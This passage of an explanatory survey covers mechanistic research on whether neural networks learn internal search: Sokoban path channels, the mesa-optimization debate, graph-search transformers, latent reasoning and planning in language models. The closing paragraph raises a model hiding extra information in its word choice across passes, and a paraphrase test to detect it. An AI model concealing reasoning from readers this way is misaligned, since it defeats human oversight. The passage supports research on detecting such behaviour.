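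The network had also learned to gain extra time to compute by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step slightly reduced its reward. Most of these cycles began within the first five steps of a level, and making the network wait for six steps removed about 75% of these early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of idle steps, the network then made the same moves as it had after the cycle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of the levels.

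On hard levels, the network's plan was usually worse than average when a cycle began. The F1 score, which penalizes both false and missing arrows, measured how well the arrows matched later moves. The score was 51% at the start of a cycle and 68% at comparable moments outside one. It rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 otherwise. Some cycles may be accidental, but most seem to give the network time to plan.

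A network that gets better results with more time may not be comparing alternatives. A method that gradually improves a single plan would also benefit from more time, just as Newton's method calculates a square root more accurately with more iterations. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore distinguish having a plan from searching. Their definition of search is close to the narrow view, and the candidates being compared can be partial plans.

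They found little evidence of search in this sense. The network sometimes replaced one plan with another, but they did not find two plans present at the same time. A probe for the value of each plan failed. The thinking time a level required also did not correlate with the number of nodes A* expanded on it. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search.

### How the network builds a path

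A year later, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, members of the same group (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined this network's weights as well as its activations and changed their assessment. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the level. They found that many channels stand for a direction. A high value in a "box right" channel means that the network will push a box to the right from that square, so researchers can read the plan without a probe.

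Of the 96 channels, 59 carry parts of a path. When the researchers erased what those channels had stored from earlier steps, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 path channels chosen at random lowered it by 41.3%. The other 37 include channels that hold information such as the locations of targets and the next move, as well as 21 that the researchers could not interpret.

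The network builds a path through a few simple operations, which it repeats at every tick:

1. Weights that respond to boxes and targets activate the first few squares of a path. These squares lead away from each box and backward from each target.
2. Other weights extend the path by copying its activation to the next square in the same direction. Weaker weights carry it around corners, so a path tends to run straight until something stops it.
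3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop the extension. Similar signals stop it at targets.
4. The negative values spread back along a path that has run into an obstacle and erase its last few squares.
5. When several directions are active on one square, each suppresses the others, and the strongest one survives.

The fourth operation lets the network backtrack. In one large level, a path growing backward from the target reached a junction and continued straight up. It then turned, ran into a wall and shrank back, and a different path grew from the junction and reached the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network tried to plan a path through the wall instead of backtracking.

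They repeated the intervention on cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. The intervention prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the channels for moves more than about ten steps away, but in only 48.9% of cases in the channels for earlier moves. They suggest that negative values in the short-term channels often serve other purposes. The network resembles depth-first search in retreating from dead ends, but it keeps no list of untried alternatives, and the weakened path stops suppressing the others.

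The fifth operation supplies the evidence that was missing in 2024. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, both routes were active at first with similar strength. Within about two steps, the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes remained active. This shows that the network can hold two partial plans at once and that they compete to determine which one it follows.

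The arrows omit the order of moves, but the separate channels for near and distant moves partly make up for this. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network keeps the later push in a long-term channel, then moves that information to a short-term channel once the first box has passed.

The path channels are also better than the earlier probes for controlling the network. On 10,000 moves from standard levels, changing the box channels made the network switch to a chosen action 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the box probe. For the agent's own movements, the channels worked 53.2% of the time and the probe 20.7%. Changing the channels that gather the next move just before the output worked 99.7% of the time, but those channels carry no information about the longer plan.

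Another test was to repair the network's failure on large levels. Paths fade as they get longer because the network learned on small levels, and on a simple zigzag level it failed on any grid larger than 15 by 15. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend paths by 1.2 allowed it to solve zigzags up to 25 by 25 and, according to the paper's appendix, a version of the backtracking level up to 40 by 40, though the main text gives a factor of 1.4 for that size. With a factor of 1.4, the planning could also become chaotic and get stuck in loops. In breadth-first search, an entry on the frontier does not fade with distance.

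The four other DRC networks the researchers trained from different starting weights developed similar channels and extension weights. The explanation still does not cover what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why a small, apparently irrelevant change to a level can lead to a different plan.

### Does the Sokoban network search?

The network chooses between paths by the strength of the activation that reaches the target, not by length, even though its training reward included a small penalty for each step. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in 2025 by starting the network with two partly built paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer path because that one arrived with a stronger activation. When they left the longer path three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one.

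In ordinary play, the network usually chooses a short path because short paths need fewer ticks to connect a box with a target. Breadth-first search also favours short routes, because it extends all routes at the same rate. But the network, unlike breadth-first search, extends paths from both ends, abandons many of them and can choose wrongly when two arrive at nearly the same time.

On the narrow view, then, the network does search, though among few candidates. It generates partial paths, rejects those that run into obstacles and chooses between competing ones. Rejecting a path depends on predicting what would happen, so the network meets at least part of Vendrov's stricter requirement that a search evaluate consequences. Whether it also meets the 2019 definition depends on the clause about an explicit objective. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that it does, and present the network as a mesa-optimizer.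 They regard the strength of a path as a learned value function, because targets support a path and obstacles weaken it.

This is reasonable if any component that ranks the candidates counts as an objective. It is doubtful under a stricter definition, because the same numbers store the path, help to extend it and determine whether it is chosen. Nobody has found a separate representation of the goal that the network uses to score plans.

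This also suggests a different reading of the negative results from 2024. The tests looked for a value attached to each plan and for an amount of work similar to that of A*. The network has competing paths but no such separate values, and it extends many paths at once, while A* expands one node at a time. A test for a list of unexpanded states would probably have failed too. NicholasKees and janus warned about this kind of mistake, and the researchers corrected it by examining the network's own units.

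People who see search and heuristics as two ends of a range can place the network in between. Each weight pattern applies a simple local rule, such as "continue in the same direction", and together the rules find paths and back out of dead ends. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted that networks would learn stacks of heuristics rather than clean algorithms. This network partly fits that description, with its redundant channels and its bias towards straight lines, but it also repeats the same few operations at every tick, as a clean algorithm would. On the behavioural view, the network is an optimizing system because it gets boxes to their targets from many different starting positions, and the details of its paths matter only for predicting where it will fail.

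This network fits Wentworth's definition better than Leela does. The targets are part of each level, so an experimenter can change the network's goal by moving them, without changing any weights. The network also works with new wall layouts, more boxes than its training levels had, and some larger grids. It is retargetable within the class of problems where the goal is to put boxes on marked squares. A different kind of goal, such as keeping every box away from the marked squares, would require different weights, because the existing ones always extend paths towards a target.

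## Whether a network of fixed depth can search, and whether training favours it

The Sokoban network runs the same three layers repeatedly, so it can apply one learned rule, such as "extend the path by a square", as often as a level requires. An ordinary transformer runs each layer only once per forward pass, and each layer has its own weights. If layer 4 needs an operation that layer 3 already performs, that operation must be learned again in layer 4's weights. The network produces its output after the last layer, even if the search is incomplete.

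### What a fixed number of layers allows

Millidge thought this would make it hard to build a powerful optimizer inside a transformer. He argued that direct optimizers typically need a lot of iteration and branching, and that a forward pass supports neither. Kulveit found this too confident. He thought the idea that optimizers need recurrence comes from classical graph search, and that nobody knows what they need in general. Networks without loops can compute a very wide range of functions, and he did not rule out that some of them are direct optimizers. He also noted that language models imitate goal-directed people quite well, which suggested to him that something close to search happens within a forward pass.

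A language model spreads its imitation over hundreds of passes, so the point about imitation has little bearing on a single pass. Kulveit's doubt about classical search is more convincing. For example, a network might have to work out whether square 0 leads to square 1,024 in a corridor of numbered squares, each with a one-way door to the next. If it keeps a frontier and advances one step per layer, it reaches only square 10 after ten layers.

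But the network can also work on every square at once. It starts with all the one-step segments, such as 0 to 1 and 1 to 2. The first layer joins neighbouring segments, so 0 to 1 and 1 to 2 become 0 to 2. The second joins two-step segments into four-step ones. After ten layers the segments are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps long, and one of them runs from square 0 to square 1,024.

This method saves layers by doing more work in each. The network joins about 1,000 pairs per layer, or 10,000 in total, whereas a single frontier would take 1,024 steps. In a graph with branches, it has to store a set of reachable nodes for every node, which can mean a million entries for 1,000 nodes. That is feasible when the whole graph fits in the prompt, but chess has far too many positions for a network to store a segment for each. Joining segments therefore avoids the depth limit only for problems small enough to hold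 in the activations all at once.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, construct transformers that combine this doubling with a depth-first search. With k layers, where k is at least 3, the network can look

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps ahead before it picks its next node. Three layers look 2 steps ahead, six layers 9 and ten layers 129. The reach falls short of 1,024 because the early layers have to collect each node's neighbours before any doubling can start.

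### The dispute over training

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training may never produce them. Hubinger and colleagues gave two main reasons why it might. The first is compression. A network could get through a long, complicated maze by storing every turn, which takes more room the longer the maze is, or by storing a short procedure that finds a path through any maze. If training is biased towards policies with short descriptions, it may produce the general procedure even if the network is trained on only one maze.

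Their second reason is the diversity of the task. Training can apply only so much optimization, which they measure in bits, and it can go into rules for particular situations or into building a search. Let P be the total and N the number of situations, each of which needs a policy of its own. A search that contributes x bits in every situation costs f(x) bits to build. Each situation then receives

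(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. Suppose P is 1,000 and a search that contributes 20 bits costs 500. With 10 situations, rules alone supply 100 bits each, and the search lowers this to 50 + 20 = 70. With 100 situations, rules alone supply only 10 bits each, and the search raises this to 5 + 20 = 25. In this example search pays off once there are more than 25 situations.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its result depends heavily on the assumption that no rule helps in more than one situation. In practice, a rule such as "castle early" is useful in thousands of chess positions. Rules that work in many situations reduce the effective number of situations, which makes the advantage of search smaller.

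The 2019 paper also describes features of training that work against search. A penalty on description length should favour search, but a penalty on running time should discourage it, because training can work out heuristics in advance and save time when the network runs. Gradient descent also improves a network through small changes, so it may never reach a search algorithm that is useless until most of its parts are in place.

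In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov attacks the compression argument. The argument's measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that does the job, which ignores running time. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order, is one of the simplest sorting methods by that measure. A list of ten different items has 3,628,800 possible orders, so bogosort needs about that many shuffles on average.

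Human programmers prefer short programs because their time costs more than the computer's. Vendrov argues that gradient descent instead works within fixed limits on computation and memory. His example is a network with at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiply-and-add operations per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Training optimises for the best approximate answer within those limits, and any computation used for search is unavailable for better rules.

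He also thinks that gradient descent favours a low norm, which in practice often means small weights. The network with the smallest weights may not have the shortest description. For example, a network can pass a number on unchanged through one connection with a weight of 1, or through ten parallel connections with weights of 0.1. The squared weights add up to 1 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so a preference for small weights favours the second network, even though it takes longer to describe.

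One commenter replied that gradient descent could favour simple behaviours without measuring their descriptions, because if simple behaviours fill larger regions of the space of possible weights, training from a random starting point is more likely to end up in one of those regions. Vendrov answered that a model consisting of a single square matrix generally has no description shorter than the matrix. His counterexample shows that the commenter's claim needs further assumptions, but the claim may still hold for large networks.

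Vendrov made an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes. Rules offer no shortcut there, so search requires little or nothing extra, and he expected networks to learn it.

Wentworth replied with two further arguments. First, a general search need not be slow, because problem relaxation supplies heuristics for many kinds of problem. Second, a recursive search, which can call itself on its own subproblems, can replace many fixed routines.

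Vendrov called Wentworth's first argument a strong one for expecting something like A* inside trained systems, and said the reply as a whole had moved him substantially towards that view. He thought recursion was an even stronger reason, though only in recurrent networks. He still considered the compression argument wrong for current training methods.

His restriction to recurrent networks matters because a transformer that searches ten steps deep, one step per layer, needs ten copies of the same operation. Training has to learn each copy separately, which loses much of the saving in description length.

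### Networks trained on graphs

Researchers can generate endless new graph problems, which makes it easy to rule out memorization. Vendrov also expected networks to search on this kind of task, so finding search there would not be evidence against his view.

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million weights on 150,000 random trees of 16 nodes. The prompt lists a tree's edges, then names the goal (a node at the end of a branch) and the root, and the network has to write the path from the root to the goal. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. It cannot write out intermediate steps before choosing its first branch, so it has to work out that choice in a single forward pass.

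The network does this by starting at the goal:

1. The first layer copies the start of each edge to the position of its end, so that one position holds the whole edge. It also copies the goal to the last position in the prompt.
2. The next layer finds the edge that ends at the goal and copies over the node where that edge starts, which is one level up.
3. Each later layer repeats this from the node just found. Six layers can therefore climb five levels.

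To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues took pairs of trees that had the same node a certain number of levels above the goal but differed elsewhere. They ran the network on one tree, but replaced the output of the layer thought to find that node with the same layer's output from the other tree. If the account is right, this swap should not matter. The network kept nearly all of its performance for paths of up to five steps.

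On longer paths, the network also climbs from several other nodes at the same time. It stores these pieces of path at positions it no longer needs, such as commas, and then joins them to the path from the goal. Replacing the stored pieces had no effect on paths of up to four steps, very little effect on paths of five, and a clear effect on longer ones. As a fallback, the last two layers favour any child of the current node that has children of its own.

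The researchers call the main method backward chaining, and on the narrow view it is hardly a search. A node in a tree has only one parent, so a network that climbs from the goal never has to choose between paths, as it would at every branch if it went down from the root.

That trick fails in graphs where a node can have several parents. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, used acyclic graphs of this kind and asked the network for the next node on a path from a start to a goal. Performance depended heavily on the training data. In ordinary random graphs, a network rarely needs to look more than one or two steps ahead, and a network trained on them did badly on problems that required five.

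The researchers then generated graphs in which simple rules were no help and different amounts of look-ahead were needed equally often. After training on 883 million of these examples, a six-layer network solved nearly all new problems, including those that required 20 steps. Another network, trained on problems of up to 12 steps, could also solve those of 13 and 14 steps, but nothing longer.

Saparov and colleagues looked for the algorithm by changing individual attention weights, keeping those that mattered for the answer, and working out which nodes each one depended on. The algorithm they found matches the doubling method. At each node's position, the network stores a set of nodes reachable from that node, and each layer merges overlapping sets. This algorithm explained almost all of the examples in the trained networks, and the researchers did not find it in an untrained one. The merges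 often joined smaller sets than were available, which helps explain why the second network failed beyond 14 steps.

Merging sets comes closer to search in the narrow sense than backward chaining does. If the network picks the neighbour of the start whose set contains the goal, it has stored where each option leads and used that to choose. It also does a lot of computation that no classical search would do, because it computes these sets for nodes unrelated to the start or the goal.

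As the graphs grew, the share of training runs that succeeded fell towards zero when network size was held constant. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, Saparov and colleagues saw no clear relation between a network's size and the training it needed, and they concluded that scale alone is unlikely to produce robust search. But all of these networks were small compared with current language models, and the researchers say that much larger models, looped layers or a better order of training examples might change the result.

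A network can also do well on a graph problem without joining paths. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grids and poor generalization on graphs made of disconnected chains. A likely reason is that nodes in a grid have something like coordinates. If every arrow points north or east, a network can tell whether one node leads to another by comparing their coordinates. Disconnected chains do not fit into such a simple space.

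### Holding several paths at once

A language model can get past the limit of a single pass by running again on its own output. When that output is a word, the model has to commit to one option. In a graph problem, for example, it writes "B" or "C" and continues from there. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) presents Coconut, a method in which the model feeds a list of activations, called a continuous thought, back in without first turning it into a word.

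A list of numbers can represent a mixture. If (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) stand for B, C and D, then (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) represents all three with different weights. Coconut did better than written chains of thought on ProsQA, a set of problems that require a lot of planning. The paper argues that Coconut's continuous thoughts hold several possible next steps, so the model can search breadth-first instead of committing early to one path.

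In principle such a search is possible. *MUX* (2026) proves that a sequence of continuous tokens can carry the two sets that breadth-first search needs at each step, the nodes just discovered and all those discovered so far. In trained models, *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) measured how closely each continuous thought resembled the network's representation of each node. After i thoughts, nodes within i steps of the start scored much higher than more distant ones, and nodes on the frontier scored highest. Like a probe, this comparison shows that the information is present but not whether the network uses it.

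Later work suggests that the pattern depends on how the model was trained. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) compares three ways of getting a model to reason with continuous thoughts, and only models trained from scratch showed signs of holding several candidates. In ordinary language models, with or without further training, the mixture collapsed or went unused, and some models found shortcuts instead. The paper suggests that learning to predict text teaches a model to settle on a single word. For models trained from scratch, success depended on the length of the list of numbers that represents each thought, not the number of layers. That makes sense if the list serves as a frontier. A tree with three branches per node has 59,049 nodes at the tenth step, and a short list cannot keep that many apart.

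*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) repeated the Coconut measurements with control models. Models not trained on continuous thoughts never formed the frontier, so the pattern is not just a product of the graph task. The paper also points out that real superposition requires the model to hold incorrect candidates that compete with the correct one. Probability spread over several nodes at the right distance does not by itself show this competition.

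A model can also take more steps without writing words by repeating some of its layers. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examined Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion weights. It has two layers at the start, a block of four that can repeat any number of times, and two at the end. With 32 repeats, a pass would run through 132 layers.

The researchers tracked the probability Huginn gave each answer to a multiple-choice question as the block repeated. Huginn first spread probability over several answers, then began to favour one. In 32% of cases it later switched to another, which improved accuracy by 34%. The answer it dropped was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. When the researchers replaced plausible wrong answers with unrelated ones, this early phase was 54% shorter.

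The paper calls this search and backtracking, but a model that only added up evidence would also change its answer when later evidence outweighed earlier evidence, and it would settle faster when the wrong answers were implausible. The same doubt arose when the Sokoban network changed its plans, and researchers had to examine the network's weights to resolve it.

### Planning ahead in ordinary text

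Most language models write one word (or one token, which may be part of a word) per pass and have no training in continuous thoughts. They may still choose a later word in advance. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the best-known example, which comes from a 2025 study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to write a line that rhymed with one ending in "grab it". Before it wrote the first word, its activations already represented both "rabbit" and "habit". It normally ended the line with "rabbit". When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", it wrote a different line that ended with "habit".

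Haiku had two possible endings available and used one of them to shape the words leading up to it. The experiment does not show whether Haiku compared the two endings, and the same is true of Leela's two lines of play.

Nainani and colleagues turned this example into a general test. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations down into a large number of features, few of them active at once. A feature counts as planning for a later word if it meets two criteria:

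- **Future-token encoding:** the later word is among those that the feature promotes most strongly.
- **Precursor influence:** suppressing the feature early changes the next word and at least one word in between, and the later word no longer appears.

If a feature promotes the later word but matters only just before the model writes it, the model is improvising.

When they applied the test to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, no feature met both criteria. Given a similar rhyming task, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The features for "habit" mattered only at the last word, where cues about sound and about compulsion ("had to") seem to have combined to produce it. A reader could not tell from the two rhymes that only one of the models had planned.

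The researchers also ran the test on 60 short programming tasks that Gemma could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and gave neither label to the rest. In one task, the program had to sort pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. While Gemma was predicting a comma, a feature already promoted the "1" that came eight tokens later. When the researchers suppressed that feature, Gemma closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

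Another of their examples is less convincing. To compute a tetrahedral number, Gemma wrote a formula containing the factor (n + 2). The researchers traced its plan for the "2" back to a feature in the first layer, at the word "find" in the prompt. The network has done very little computation by that point, so the feature may stand for something much vaguer than a plan to write that digit. The researchers acknowledge that some features have several unrelated meanings.

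An earlier version of Gemma, not trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On the tetrahedral problem, it planned for both the "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, it wrote the correct formula. Of their results, this is the closest to search in the narrow sense, because the model had two plans and they affected what it wrote. But the test requires only one future word, which the model could retrieve directly from memory.

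Evidence about longer stretches of text is weaker. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the next paragraph from a model's activations at the preceding paragraph break. With Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, their better method produced text that scored 0.55 for similarity to the real paragraph, about the same as text written from the paragraph's first five tokens (0.50). Text written without any context scored 0.20, and text written with the full context scored 0.82. When they tried to reconstruct an outline of a whole answer, they could recover its general subject but did less well on the rest.

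Pochinkov and colleagues also measured when information about a new topic appears in Gemma 2 9B. Similarity to the second paragraph's topic averaged 0.12 before the paragraph break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They take this as moderate evidence that the model is relatively myopic. Their definition of planning requires only that someone can decode upcoming content from the activations, so a model that remembered a topic from its instructions would also count as planning.

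### Search written out in text

A model that can output its steps as text needs much less look-ahead in each pass. On the delivery robot's map, it could list each node that depth-first search visits, including the dead end at E. The text then shows which nodes the search has visited and which it can return to, so each pass has to find only the next node.

Ma and Sojoudi prove that two layers are enough for a full depth-first search of this kind. The prompt gives the start and end of each edge at separate positions. The first layer copies the start to the position of the end, as Brinkmann and colleagues observed in their trained network. The second layer can then find the edges that leave the current node and skip nodes that already appear in the text.

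With only one layer, the network has to be much wider. Ma and Sojoudi measure representation size as the number of attention heads times the width times the number of bits per value. For graphs with N nodes and many edges, this size must grow as N² with one layer, but only as N log N with two. For 1,000 nodes, ignoring constant factors, that is a million compared with about 10,000. Trees are easier because there is at most one path between two nodes. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that a single layer can find the path in a tree if it writes out the steps.

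Ma and Sojoudi also prove that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search through an idealized form of gradient descent and then apply it to new graphs. Their proof assumes carefully chosen training data. In experiments by Saparov and colleagues, three-layer networks learned to continue written depth-first searches at every graph size tested, but they had more difficulty as the graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples but used more computation in total.

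Writing out a search also takes many words, since the model may have to write nearly every node in the graph, along with the returns from dead ends. To be sure of avoiding every wrong turn, it would have to do the whole search within a pass. The deeper networks that Ma and Sojoudi construct check a limited distance ahead before each written step, which avoids some dead ends but does not guarantee a short search.

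A separate program can also do the bookkeeping. *LLM-First Search* (2025) describes a Tree-of-Thought breadth-first search in which an ordinary program stores the frontier and uses a language model to score each state on it. The program keeps the highest-scoring states, expands them and repeats. People would call the whole system a search, as they do AlphaZero with its tree, but the language model inside it may only be applying learned rules.

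When the model writes out its search, people can read the alternatives it considered, provided the text contains everything the later passes use. Millidge raised the possibility that an optimizer could form across several passes by hiding extra information in its choice of words. Researchers could check for this by rewording the text without changing its meaning and seeing whether the model's next steps change.
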